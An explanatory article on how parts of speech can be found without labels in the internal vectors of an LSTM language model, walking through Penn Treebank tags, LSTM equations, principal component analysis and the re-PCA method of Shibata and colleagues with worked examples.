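# Finding parts of speech in the internal vectors of LSTM language models without labels

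## Background: parts of speech, LSTM language models and principal components

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Researchers can train one on raw text alone, without grammar rules or labels for parts of speech. The question is whether a network trained only to predict the next word learns to group words by part of speech, and how researchers could detect this without labels.

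In *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020) studied an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained on Wall Street Journal articles. For each word, they averaged one of the network's internal vectors over all the word's appearances. They then computed the directions along which these averages vary most, a procedure they call re-PCA. They found that the leading direction separates verbs from nouns, while other directions separate base-form verbs from third-person singular ones and singular nouns from plurals.

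### Parts of speech and the Penn Treebank tags

A part of speech (POS) is a grammatical class of words, such as noun or verb. A Greek grammar from about 100 BC, usually credited to Dionysius Thrax, lists eight parts of speech, and descriptions of European languages kept to that list for most of the next two thousand years.

A part of speech is defined by how its words relate to neighbouring words and which affixes they take. English nouns can follow "a" or "this", and most have a plural; English verbs take endings such as "-s" and "-ing". Words in the same class only tend to have similar kinds of meaning, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, a chapter of their standard textbook. School definitions say that a noun names a person, place or thing and a verb names an action, but "pacing" in "his pacing annoyed everyone" is a noun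 that names an action. Defining classes by neighbouring words matters for a network trained only on text, because the text contains those words but not the things that nouns name.

The classes may also not exist in every language. Some linguists argue that Riau Indonesian and Tongan do not distinguish nouns from verbs at all, so a noun–verb split inside a model of English would be a feature of English that the model learned from its training text.

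To check a grouping of words against grammar, one needs text in which somebody has marked the classes. The usual choice for English is the Penn Treebank, a collection whose makers tagged about 7 million words between 1989 and 1996, Wall Street Journal articles among them. A tag is a short code for a part of speech. The Penn set has 36 of them, plus 12 for punctuation and currency symbols, and five come up repeatedly in the 2020 result:

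| Tag | Class | Examples | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| VB | verb, base form | eat, draw | they want to *eat* |
| VBZ | verb, third-person singular present | eats, draws | she *eats* |
| NN | noun, singular or mass | llama, snow | a *llama* |
| NNS | noun, plural | llamas, goats | many *llamas* |
| CD | cardinal number | one, two, 70 | *70* children |

These distinctions are finer than those of school grammar, and they depend on use as well as spelling. "Eat" is tagged VB in "they want to eat" but VBP in "they eat". "One" is normally tagged as a number, but *The Penn Treebank*, by Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, describes a rule that makes it NN when it heads a noun phrase, as in "the one". A program first tagged every word, with an error rate of 2–6% in the project's later years, and human annotators then corrected its output. When they could not settle a word's class, they could leave it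 with more than one tag. Jurafsky and Martin put human accuracy at tagging English at about 97%, so even a perfect account of grammar would sometimes disagree with the tags.

Because a word's tag depends on its use, it helps to distinguish words from their occurrences. An occurrence is one appearance of a word in running text; "the llama saw the goat" has five occurrences but only four words, since "the" appears twice. Linguists call occurrences tokens and distinct words types. Jurafsky and Martin report that 86% of the roughly 51,000 words in the Wall Street Journal part of the Treebank only ever have one tag. The other 14% are mostly common words, such as "that", "back" and "down", and they make up 55% of all occurrences. A method that gives each word a single averaged vector therefore suits most of the vocabulary, but it may blend different uses of the words that make up more than half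 of the text.

### Words of one class occur in similar surroundings

In the 1950s the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that one can learn a great deal about a word from the words around it, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, illustrate it with "ongchoi", a word few English speakers know. If someone reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, is superb over rice, and has leaves that go with salty sauces, they will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear with similar words.

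That example is about meaning, but grammar works in much the same way, except that the neighbouring words that matter are closer and more ordinary. The invented word "blick" must be a base-form verb in "she wants to blick it", because "eat", "buy" and "draw" fit between "wants to" and "it" but "llama" does not. In "two blicks are missing" it is a plural noun, and in "she blicks it every day" it is a third-person verb. A reader can tag the word in each sentence without knowing what it means. "Eat", "buy" and "draw" have little in common as actions, but they fit the same set of gaps.

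Counting which words appear near each other can group words by topic rather than by part of speech. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia for four words. "Cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, and "strawberry" has a similar profile, with 60 and 0. "Digital" occurs near "computer" 1,670 times and near "pie" 5 times, and "information" is similar, with 3,325 and 5. These counts group the fruits together and the computing words together, even though "digital" is an adjective and "information" is a noun. A network that has learned the statistics of its text might organise its vectors by topic, by part of speech, or by both, so the 2020 finding about verbs and nouns is informative.

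### Next-word prediction

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "Thanks for all the", for example, it should give some probability to "fish". Training the model needs no human labels, because the right answer is the next word in the text. *RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the procedure. At each position the model computes its probabilities, and the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 1.4 for a probability of 0.25 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then shifts all the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and continues along the text, usually going through all of it many times.

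Grammatical class helps a language model predict the next word, even though the training task never mentions nouns or verbs. A base-form verb is likely after "wants to", and a plural noun is likely after "two". Sometimes the useful word is much earlier in the sentence. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The flights the airline was canceling were full", "was" is easy to predict because it directly follows the singular "airline". Giving "were" a reasonable probability is harder, because it depends on the plural "flights", with a singular noun and a singular verb in between. To do well on such sentences, a model has to retain some information about the earlier noun's number.

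A network computes with numbers, so each word enters it as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights. A word has the same embedding wherever it occurs.

Learning to predict the next word might bring words of one class together inside the network, because the network computes its next-word probabilities from an internal vector. If two different stretches of text have similar continuations, similar vectors will work for both, and training tends to produce them. In its summary of a line of theoretical work, *Structure Before Collapse*, a paper on how such arrangements form during training, describes the probability distribution over next words as a bridge that aligns the vectors of different contexts. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that word embeddings trained on this task fall into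 clusters, and it defines "semantic" broadly enough to include tense and whether a word is a verb. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces structure in learned vectors to how often pairs of words occur near each other. It finds the predicted structure both in simple word-embedding models and in transformers, the design behind current large language models. The structure survives considerable disturbance of those frequencies because many words contribute to it together.

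So there are good general reasons to expect some kind of order, but we have to measure whether differences of grammar or of topic are larger in a given network.

### The LSTM

A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and carries a vector forward from each word to the next, so earlier words can affect later predictions. The simplest version uses the same vector to make the current prediction and to store information for later ones, and in practice the vector holds mostly recent information. Training is also difficult because of the vanishing gradient problem, in which the correction signal is multiplied at every word as it passes backwards through the text and often shrinks to almost nothing.

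The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a separate running memory. At each word it computes four internal vectors, all of the same length. In the notation of Shibata and colleagues, where the subscript t marks the current word and t−1 the one before it, they are:

| Vector | Equation | Range of each number |
|---|---|---|
| forget vector | fₜ = σ(A xₜ) | 0 to 1 |
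| context-update vector | uₜ = σ(B xₜ) ⊙ tanh(C xₜ) | −1 to 1 |
| context vector | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + uₜ | no fixed limit |
| output vector | hₜ = tanh(cₜ) ⊙ σ(D xₜ) | −1 to 1 |

The input vector xₜ concatenates the embedding of the current word, the previous context vector cₜ₋₁, the previous output vector hₜ₋₁ and the constant 1, which lets each equation include a fixed offset. A, B, C and D are weight matrices learned during training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh to a value between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element.

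The forget vector f controls how much of the old memory stays. A 1 in some position keeps the number there, and a 0 erases it. The context-update vector u is what the current word adds to the memory. Its candidate values, positive or negative, come from tanh(C x), and σ(B x) scales them, possibly to zero. The context vector c, which many authors call the cell state, is the resulting running memory. The output vector h, often called the hidden state, is a squeezed and filtered copy of c, and the network predicts the next word from it.

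Suppose one position in c holds 2, and a new word arrives with f = 1 and u = 1. The value becomes 3. It stays at 3 if the next word has f = 1 and u = 0, but −1 replaces it if that word has f = 0 and u = −1. Values can accumulate over many words, so c mixes information from the current word with whatever remains from earlier ones. The output vector loses some of this detail, because tanh(3) and tanh(4) are both close to 1.

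The vector u contains only what the current word adds, but unlike the word's embedding, it can vary with context. Because x includes the previous c and h, "back" can produce a different u after "the" than after "to", while its embedding is the same in both cases.

For the prediction itself, the network computes softmax(W hₜ + b), where W and b are further weights and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. (The 2020 paper prints the index of h as t+1 in this formula. Since it defines hₜ as the output after word t, the index should be t.)

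Shibata and colleagues call this the standard version of the LSTM and cite a survey of LSTM designs, *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015), but their equations differ from the survey's standard design. In their 2020 equations, the whole previous context vector feeds into every gate (the σ terms) and into the candidate value. In the survey's design, each position of the memory affects the gates only at its own position, through links called peepholes. Its output gate uses the new memory rather than the old, and its candidate value does not depend directly on the memory. The textbook version by Jurafsky and Martin has no links from the memory to the gates.

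Someone repeating the work with an off-the-shelf LSTM would thus probably run a slightly different network. I don't expect this to matter much, because in the survey's 5,400 training runs, Greff and colleagues found that none of eight variants significantly improved on the standard design. They also found that its most critical parts were the forget gate and the tanh applied to the memory. But their tasks were speech, handwriting and music, so the evidence for language models is indirect.

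### Principal component analysis

Running an LSTM over a corpus produces a vector for every occurrence of a word, and each vector has perhaps a thousand dimensions, too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so one can plot the vectors along only those directions.

The computation starts from the covariance matrix S, a square table with one row and one column for each position in the vectors. The entry for positions j and k records how far the two rise and fall together across the data, and the diagonal holds the variance of each position on its own. For any direction a, written as a vector of length 1, the variance of the data along it is aᵀSa. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the direction with the largest variance must satisfy

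S a = λ a

Multiplying a by S only stretches it. A vector with this property is called an eigenvector of S. The stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue, which equals the variance along that direction. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the first principal component. The next largest gives the second, which is at right angles to the first and uncorrelated with it, and so on. Dividing an eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of total variance that its component accounts for. A data point's position along a component is called its score.

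In a toy example with two numbers per word, "eat" is (2, 1), "buy" is (1, 2), "llama" is (−2, −1) and "goat" is (−1, −2). The mean is zero, each position has a variance of 3.33, and the covariance between the two is 2.67. The eigenvalues are 6 and 0.67, so the first component, which runs along the diagonal, accounts for 90% of the variance. Both verbs score 2.12 on it and both nouns score −2.12. The second component groups "eat" with "goat" and "buy" with "llama", which doesn't match any grammatical distinction. The sign of each component is arbitrary because reversing an eigenvector gives an equally good one, so the verbs could appear on either side of a plot.

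PCA is unsupervised in the sense that it computed all this without a label marking "eat" as a verb. Jolliffe and Cadima give a real example that uses nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from a group of early mammals. The first component, with 78.8% of the variance, corresponded to overall size. The second, with 16.7%, contrasted length with height and width. On a plot of the two, the teeth formed a compact cluster and a broader group, which Jolliffe and Cadima take to be one known species and a related animal not yet identified. PCA used no species names, and people interpreted the results afterwards.

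Shibata and colleagues use the Penn tags in the same way. They train the network on raw text, apply PCA to the vectors alone, and use the tags only to colour the points on the plot. The more common approach is to train a probe, a classifier that learns from tagged examples to predict a word's part of speech from its vector. A probe can use a direction along which the vectors hardly vary, as long as it helps predict the tags. PCA ignores the tags and finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. A grammatical distinction that shows up in the first component is therefore among the largest differences in the data, but one with little variance can be present in the vectors without appearing on the plot.

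The choice of data in the table also affects which differences count as large. A word that occurs ten thousand times contributes ten thousand vectors, and a few such words can dominate the covariance matrix. re-PCA avoids this by averaging the vectors for each word, so that each word counts once. Labels can still influence the results if a researcher looks through fifty components and displays the ones where the colours separate best, because the tags have then guided the choice. Using the first component involves no such choice, so the split between verbs and nouns is the part of the 2020 result least affected by labels.

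## Training the model and choosing which internal vector to record

### The text and the network

The 2020 result comes from one small network trained on Wall Street Journal sentences from the Penn Treebank. Shibata and colleagues set aside an evenly spaced 10% of the sentences for testing. The Treebank gives a syntax tree for each sentence, which shows how its words group into phrases, and most of their paper is about whether an LSTM keeps track of those phrases. To study this, they wrote the trees as brackets in the text. For example, "A nonexecutive director" is a noun phrase (NP) made up of a determiner (DT), an adjective (JJ) and a noun (NN). With plain brackets and no words it becomes "( )", and with labelled brackets it becomes "(NP (DT DT) (JJ JJ) (NN NN) NP)". The network processes each bracket, including any label, as a word.

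They trained networks on five versions of the corpus:

| Version | What the network reads | Length of each vector | Precision on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paren | plain brackets | 100 | – |
| Tag | labelled brackets | 200 | – |
| Paren+W | plain brackets and words | 1,000 | 0.78 |
| Tag+W | labelled brackets and words | 1,000 | 0.86 |
| Words | words only | 1,000 | 0.49 |

The search for parts of speech uses only the Words network. The other four versions contain information from human annotators, so finding grammar in them would be weak evidence that a network can learn it from raw text.

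The Words network has an embedding layer, a single LSTM layer and a softmax layer. Shibata and colleagues trained it for 20 epochs, or passes through the training text, with Adam, a common algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. They kept the weights from the epoch with the best accuracy on the test sentences. Of the five versions, only Words had dropout, which sets a random share of the numbers to zero during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. The share was 0.2 for the embeddings and 0.5 for the output vectors.

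A precision of 0.49, pooled over all words, means that the network's top guess for the next word was right about half the time. That seems high for newspaper prose, but the paper doesn't report perplexity, the usual measure for language models, so it is hard to compare the network with others. Using the test sentences to help choose the epoch may have raised the figure slightly. This matters little for the POS analysis, which only needs a network that has learned a good deal about which words follow which. The higher precision with brackets makes sense because a bracket shows where a phrase begins or ends, which narrows down the next word. On raw text, the network has to infer phrase boundaries from the words themselves.

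The 2020 paper does not give the number of sentences. Okamoto, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2018) describe an earlier stage of the same project in *Toward Understanding of How LSTMs Internally Represent Syntactic Information* (Okamoto is another surname of Shibata's). They started with 49,208 sentences and dropped the longest, which left 48,609. They used a ready-made LSTM from the Chainer software library. If the 2020 network used the same code, it may have been closer to the textbook LSTM than to the equations in the 2020 paper.

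### Rare words and a possible leak of labels

A language model like this one has a fixed vocabulary, so researchers often replace all rare words with one placeholder for "unknown word". In Paren+W and Tag+W, Shibata and colleagues instead replaced each infrequent word with its part of speech, which kept the vocabulary below 10,000. They do not say how they treated rare words in the Words version, which they describe as "just a set of raw words".

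If they replaced rare words with tags there too, human labels entered the supposedly unlabelled text. In "the zoo bought two axolotls", for example, "axolotls" is rare, so the network would read "the zoo bought two NNS", and training would raise the probability of NNS after "two". After "wants to", the network would sometimes have to predict VB. Each tag would behave like an extra word that appears in the contexts of a whole grammatical class, so the network would have to recognise where that class fits to predict the tag well.

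In the 2018 report, Okamoto and colleagues put the text into lower case and replaced every word that occurred six times or fewer with a tag. This left 10,011 different words, including the tags, and replaced about 1.8% of all word occurrences. But they also call brackets words. Their example sentence, "Pierre Vinken will join the board.", has seven real words (counting the full stop) and ten plain brackets. If the 1.8% includes brackets, then at that ratio the tags replaced about 4% of the real words.

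The evidence is mixed on whether the replacement was also applied to Words. The 2020 paper mentions it only for the two bracketed versions, which suggests that Words kept its rare words or used a placeholder. But Words has the same vector length as those versions, and the paper says that this length depends on vocabulary size. Without any replacement, the vocabulary would have been several times larger. The 2018 report doesn't settle the question because it predates the team's first network trained on plain text.

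A leak of this size could sharpen the split between verbs and nouns, but it probably could not produce the split by itself. At least 95% of the words to predict would still be ordinary ones, and the network would still have to group "eat" and "buy" by their surroundings. The leak might matter more for finer classes. For example, most of the different numbers in a financial newspaper are probably rare, so many of them would turn into the single token CD. Training the same network again with one placeholder for all rare words would remove the doubt.

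### What accumulates in c and what u adds

A researcher could record f, u, c or h, and the choice affects what an average over a word's occurrences will contain. If the memory starts out empty, applying the update equation repeatedly gives

cₜ = uₜ + fₜ ⊙ uₜ₋₁ + fₜ ⊙ fₜ₋₁ ⊙ uₜ₋₂ + …

The context vector c is thus the sum of contributions from the current word and all earlier words, with each earlier word's contribution multiplied by every forget value since that word.

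Many forget values are near 1, so earlier contributions often last. In Shibata and colleagues' raw-text network, most values of f were close to 0 or 1, with more near 1. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), a study of LSTMs that predict text one character at a time, had already measured how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Some forget gates were almost always above 0.9, so those positions in the memory added up their inputs. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no position held information about only the current character.

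In the Paren network, which was trained on plain brackets, one of the 100 positions in c had a correlation of 0.997 with nesting depth, the number of brackets open at that moment. When words were added to the brackets, the best position reached 0.998. A network can keep such a count by adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. For raw text, Shibata and colleagues used a weighted sum of positions in c to predict how deeply a word sits inside verb phrases. The correlation was positive, though the fit was worse than with labelled brackets. So c contains information about the sentence so far, such as how many phrases are open, and this can be the same for a noun as for a verb.

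The vector u contains only the current word's contribution to c. In the raw-text network, most of its values lie close to −1, 0 or 1, which Shibata and colleagues call semi-quantization. This happens because, after training, the σ term in the equation for u is usually near 0 or 1 and the tanh term is usually near −1 or 1. Because c sums these contributions, its values cluster around whole numbers. The output vector h has peaks near 0, ±0.75 and ±1, and the peaks near ±0.75 are consistent with tanh(1) being 0.76.

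In *Statistical Representation of Internal States of Depth Neural Networks*, the final report on the grant behind this work, Shibata (2024) compares histograms of u before and after training and concludes that training increases the quantisation. Training spreads the weights, which pushes the inputs to σ and tanh into the ranges where both functions are nearly flat. Shibata expects this to happen whenever a network with these functions learns, so the quantisation by itself is not a sign of grammar.

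It does make the word averages easier to interpret. If a position in u could only be −1, 0 or 1, its average for a word would equal the share of occurrences where the word adds 1 minus the share where it subtracts 1. An average of 0.8 for "eat" could mean that the network adds 1 at that position in 80% of its occurrences and adds nothing in the rest. An average near 0 is ambiguous because the word might never change that position or might raise and lower it equally often.

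### The nearest neighbours of "her" and "an"

To compare the vectors, Shibata and colleagues averaged each one over all occurrences of a word and looked for the words with the most similar averages. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They did this for function words, the small grammatical words such as "the" and "of". These are the results for two of the four words in their table, with the most similar word first:

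| Word | Vector | Seven most similar words, with cosines |
|---|---|---|
| her | c | his 0.70, mother 0.68, playing 0.67, mind 0.66, husband 0.65, matters 0.65, party 0.65 |
| her | u | his 0.39, my 0.33, the 0.28, its 0.26, our 0.26, your 0.26, their 0.25 |
| an | c | a 0.71, the 0.68, initial 0.68, enormous 0.67, opportunity 0.67, planned 0.67, military 0.66 |
| an | u | a 0.31, the 0.27, its 0.26, another 0.25, her 0.25, any 0.25, his 0.22 |

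All the words in the u lists can introduce a noun, as "her" does in "her book" and "an" does in "an answer". The c lists mix such words with words that often follow them, such as "mother" and "husband" after "her", or "initial" and "opportunity" after "an". When the network reads "mother" in "her mother", the contribution of "her" is often still in the memory, so the two c vectors overlap. Averaging does not remove the overlap if the words often occur together. Shibata and colleagues give the same explanation, that words which occur together become similar in c.

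The cosines are much higher in c, but this does not make c the better vector. The c averages of many words probably share a lot, such as whatever usually builds up over the course of a sentence, and this makes even unrelated words look alike. For "her", the cosines of the first and seventh neighbours differ by only 0.05 in c, compared with 0.14 in u.

The contrast between u and c is weaker for the other two words. The nearest neighbours of "his" in c are "the", "'s", "a", "their", the comma, "her" and "its", nearly as good a list as the one from u. For "a", c gives "the", "'s" and "its" along with "modest", "similar", "to" and "and". This may be because the average for a common word covers many different sentences, so traces of particular sentences partly cancel out, while those for a rare word do not. The researchers chose only four words, so it is hard to say how much better u would do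 across the vocabulary.

They also tried rounding u, so that values above 0.9 become 1, values below −0.9 become −1, and the rest become 0. The nearest neighbours of "her" are then "his", "my", "the", "its", "your", "their" and "'s". Six of these seven words were also on the list before rounding, so at least for "her", the exact sizes of the values hold little of the useful information.

### Whether u is also better than h

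Shibata and colleagues conclude that parts of speech appear in u "rather than c and h". Their evidence about c includes similarity tables and PCA plots of u and c. They give much less evidence about h, which is missing from the plots and from the table with cosines. For h, the paper prints only the seven nearest neighbours of "her", which are "my", "his", "mother", "husband", "mind", "wife" and "their". That list is worse than the one from u and a little better than the one from c, as one might expect because h is a filtered copy of c. But it covers only one word, and the network uses h to make its predictions, so the paper should have included the same plots for h.

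Some support comes from a study that used labels. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, trained small LSTM language models, with 64 numbers per vector, on text in 16 languages. At each word they recorded h, c and the input, forget and output gates. They then trained a probe on each kind of vector to predict the word's part of speech, using 90% of the occurrences for training and the rest for testing. The input and forget gates generally gave the best results, and c gave the worst.

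Qian and colleagues did not test u itself, but their input gate corresponds to the σ term in its equation. The LSTM recomputes the gates and u at each word, which may be why the current word's class is easier to read there than in the memory, which also holds information about earlier words. However, Qian and colleagues' networks started with word embeddings trained elsewhere, which may already carry information about parts of speech. A probe on the gates could partly be detecting that information rather than anything the LSTM had learned.

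The ranking changes when the question is about an earlier word. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied how an LSTM with two layers keeps track of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. They trained probes to predict the verb's number from the vectors at each word of the sentence. On sentences where the network preferred the correct verb form, these were the average accuracies in the upper layer:

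| Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| context vector c | 0.91 |
| output vector h | 0.90 |
| output gate | 0.87 |
| forget gate | 0.86 |
| input gate | 0.86 |

Here the probes on c and h score slightly higher than those on the gates. The network has to keep track of the subject's number while it reads several other words, and it can do so in its memory. In sentences where the network gave the wrong verb form the higher probability, the probe on c scored only 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

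Giulianelli and colleagues also trained separate probes on c for each position in the sentence. A probe trained at the subject worked poorly on later words, while probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked fairly well on one another's positions. The network seems to represent number differently at the noun than at the words between the noun and the verb. The average of u over a plural noun's occurrences would reflect only what happens at the noun. The noun is the right place to look for the class of the current word, but the average would not show how the network stores the information afterwards.

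### Chater and Conkey's three kinds of average

The idea of recording what each word changes is much older than the 2020 paper. Chater and Conkey's *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992) used the simple recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman had made popular. This network feeds a copy of its previous hidden state back in with each new word and has no separate memory.

Chater and Conkey first compared two ways of training such a network. Elman's method, which requires less computation, sends error corrections back only as far as the copy of the previous state, while backpropagation through time sends them back through several steps, five in these experiments. One test used strings of binary digits in which every third digit was 1 if the two random digits before it differed and 0 if they were the same. Elman's method needed far more hidden units to do comparably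 well. In another test, the network had to repeat a random string after a delay, and networks trained with Elman's method could learn only short delays. They argue that language is easier because an early word often helps to predict the words in between as well as a later one, so the information is useful at every step and does not get lost along the way.

For the language experiment, they used Elman's method to train a network with 150 hidden units on sentences from a toy grammar with 29 words, without marking where each sentence ended. Each word had its own input unit, so the inputs carried no information about which words were similar. They then averaged the network's states in three ways and used cluster analysis to group similar vectors.

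| What they averaged for each word | Clusters | Matching statistic in the text |
|---|---|---|
| the state just after the network read the word | poor: nouns and verbs partly mixed | which words tend to follow it |
| the state just before the word appeared | good: nouns separate from verbs, with kinds of noun well separated and kinds of verb less so | which words tend to precede it |
| the change in the state that the word caused | good, of similar quality | how the word changes the probabilities of what comes next |

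The state after a word must contain whatever helps predict the next word, including information about earlier words. Chater and Conkey say this is why the state was a poor basis for grouping words. The missing sentence boundaries may also have contributed. When a sentence ends in a noun, the next word starts a new sentence and may well be another noun. Nouns also follow many verbs, so grouping words by what comes next will mix some nouns with verbs.

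They checked this by counting which words followed each of the 29 words in the text and clustering the counts, which gave almost the same poor grouping as the network's states. They report similar matches for the other two averages. The network had learned the statistics well enough, and the quality of the groups depended on which statistic the average reflected. They therefore predicted that training with backpropagation through time would lead to similar clusters, but did not test this. Measured against the true probabilities, their network had an error of 0.2 per word, compared with 0.05 for Elman's. They suggest that the way they coded the input words may explain the gap.

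These results support the choice of u because the change a word causes can reveal its class better than the state it leaves behind, even in the same network. Nouns and verbs can separate in one vector and not at all in another, so a poor plot of c would not prove that a network had failed to learn the distinction. The results also weaken any claim that clusters reveal something beyond word statistics, because simple counts gave the same groups in the toy grammar. Shibata and colleagues do not compare their network with counts from the Wall Street Journal. That comparison would show how much of the structure in u is already present in the frequencies of neighbouring words.

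The vector u resembles Chater and Conkey's change vector, but the two are not the same. The change in an LSTM's memory would be cₜ − cₜ₋₁. Rearranging the update equation gives

uₜ = cₜ − fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁

cₜ − cₜ₋₁ = uₜ − (1 − fₜ) ⊙ cₜ₋₁

The change in a memory value equals u wherever the forget value f is 1. Suppose a position in the memory holds 3, and a word arrives with f = 1 and u = 1. The value becomes 4, a change of 1. If the word has f = 0 instead, the value becomes 1, a change of −2, although u is still 1. If the position had held −3 before that same word, the change would have been 4. Using u captures what the word adds, while the change also includes what the word erases, which depends on the earlier words.

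But a word also affects the memory by erasing from it, and this erasing may depend on the word's class. The network records it in the forget gate, f, which was one of the two best places to read parts of speech in experiments by Qian and colleagues. The 2020 PCA plots do not include f.

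## Computing principal components over occurrences, then over word averages

### Elman's averages

Researchers were averaging a network's vectors for each word long before re-PCA. An early example is in Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990).

Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from 29 nouns and verbs, using templates such as "human, verb of eating, food". He joined the sentences without breaks, as in "woman smash plate cat move man", into a sequence of 27,354 word occurrences. Each word entered the network as 31 digits, all 0 except a single 1 whose position identified the word, so the input contained no information about the word's class.

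The network had 150 hidden units and learned to predict the next word over six passes through the text. Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the 150 hidden values after each word. Averaging these over all occurrences of each distinct word gave 29 vectors. Hierarchical clustering arranged the vectors in a tree by joining the most similar ones into groups, then joining those into larger groups.

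The main split in the tree was between verbs and nouns. The verbs formed separate groups according to whether they always, sometimes or never take an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns divided further into humans and animals, and the inanimate nouns included groups of foods and breakable things. Chater and Conkey later got a much worse tree from the same kind of average, perhaps because their network predicted less accurately.

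Elman used averages largely for practical reasons, since more than 27,000 vectors were hard to cluster and even harder to draw. He then clustered every occurrence separately, partly because averaging can create apparent classes even without learning. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and no occurrence fell into another word's branch. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped apart from those at the end, a difference that averaging removes. The branch for "girl" showed the same pattern.

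Elman suggested PCA of the hidden vectors as a promising next step. re-PCA combines that idea with averaging, but applies it to a vocabulary with much less even word frequencies. Elman's words occurred 943 times each on average. In a million words of newspaper text, "the" occurs tens of thousands of times and many words occur only once, so the weight given to each word matters a great deal.

### Spread between words and spread within them

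PCA depends only on the covariance matrix S, so we can work out there what averaging changes. Let m be the mean of all the vectors, m_w the average for word w, and p_w the share of all occurrences that belong to w. For any occurrence x of that word,

x − m = (m_w − m) + (x − m_w)

The first bracket is the distance from the overall mean to the word's average, and the second is the distance from that average to this particular occurrence. To get S, we multiply x − m by its own transpose and average over all occurrences. The cross terms vanish because the differences x − m_w add up to zero over each word's occurrences. This leaves

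S = Σ p_w (m_w − m)(m_w − m)ᵀ + Σ p_w S_w

where both sums run over the distinct words, and S_w is the covariance matrix of the occurrences of w alone. The sum on the left is the spread between words, and the sum on the right is the spread within words. Both count a word in proportion to its frequency.

PCA over word averages uses a different matrix:

R = (1/V) Σ (m_w − m̄)(m_w − m̄)ᵀ

V is the number of distinct words, and m̄ is the unweighted mean of their average vectors. R has no within-word term, so re-PCA leaves out how a word's vector varies between contexts. Every word also has weight 1/V instead of p_w, so "llama" counts as much as "the".

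The within-word part of the variance can be large. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, measured both parts in six transformers, using about 12 million vectors from a corpus of books. In all six, the within-word share grew towards the deeper layers, where the vectors depend more on context. Shibata and colleagues don't report this share for their LSTM, although it would be easy to compute from the vectors they recorded.

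### A worked example

Suppose a text has 100 occurrences of five words, and each vector has three numbers:

| Word | Occurrences | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 80 | 0 | 4 | depends on position |
| dog, cat | 5 each | 2 | 0 | depends on position |
| eat, see | 5 each | −2 | 0 | depends on position |

The first number separates nouns from verbs, and the second separates "the" from every other word. The third is 3 near the start of a sentence, 0 in the middle and −3 near the end. Each word has two fifths of its occurrences near the start, one fifth in the middle and two fifths near the end. The three numbers are uncorrelated, so each is a principal component by itself, and the one with the largest variance comes first.

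Over all occurrences, the noun–verb number has a mean of 0, and twenty occurrences lie 2 away from it, so its variance is 20 × 4 / 100 = 0.8. The number for "the" has a mean of 3.2. Eighty occurrences lie 0.8 away and twenty lie 3.2 away, so its variance is (80 × 0.64 + 20 × 10.24) / 100 = 2.56. The position number has a mean of 0, and eighty occurrences lie 3 away, so its variance is 80 × 9 / 100 = 7.2. PCA orders directions by variance, so it would put position first and the noun–verb split last.

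Position averages to 0 for every word, so it has no variance over the five word averages. Four of the five words now lie 2 away from the mean on the noun–verb number, which raises its variance to 4 × 4 / 5 = 3.2. The variance for "the" happens to stay at 2.56, because "the" goes from 80% of the data to 20%, and both splits give the same variance. The noun–verb number now has the largest variance, so the first component separates nouns from verbs.

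We can also make the two changes separately. Taking only five representative occurrences of each word gives the words equal weight but keeps the within-word variation. Weighting each word average by the word's count removes the within-word variation but still gives frequent words more weight.

| Data for the PCA | Noun–verb | "the" against the rest | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| all occurrences | 0.8 | 2.56 | **7.2** |
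| five occurrences of each word | 3.2 | 2.56 | **7.2** |
| word averages, weighted by count | 0.8 | **2.56** | 0 |
| word averages, equal weights | **3.2** | 2.56 | 0 |

In this example, the noun–verb split appears in the first principal component only when we make both changes. In a real network, either change alone might be enough, and computing all four versions would show whether it is.

### The re-PCA procedure

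Shibata and colleagues describe re-PCA in a single sentence. Written out, it has four steps:

1. Run the trained network over text and record u at every occurrence.
2. Apply PCA to all of these vectors.
3. Average the vectors of each distinct word.
4. Apply PCA again, to the averages.

For step 3, a program can keep a running average for each word, as Yamagiwa and Shimodaira do, instead of storing every vector. If a word has occurred k times and its next vector is x, the new average is the old average plus (x − old average) / (k + 1). If the program also keeps a running average of the squared length of x, it can compute the word's variance as the mean squared length minus the squared length of the mean.

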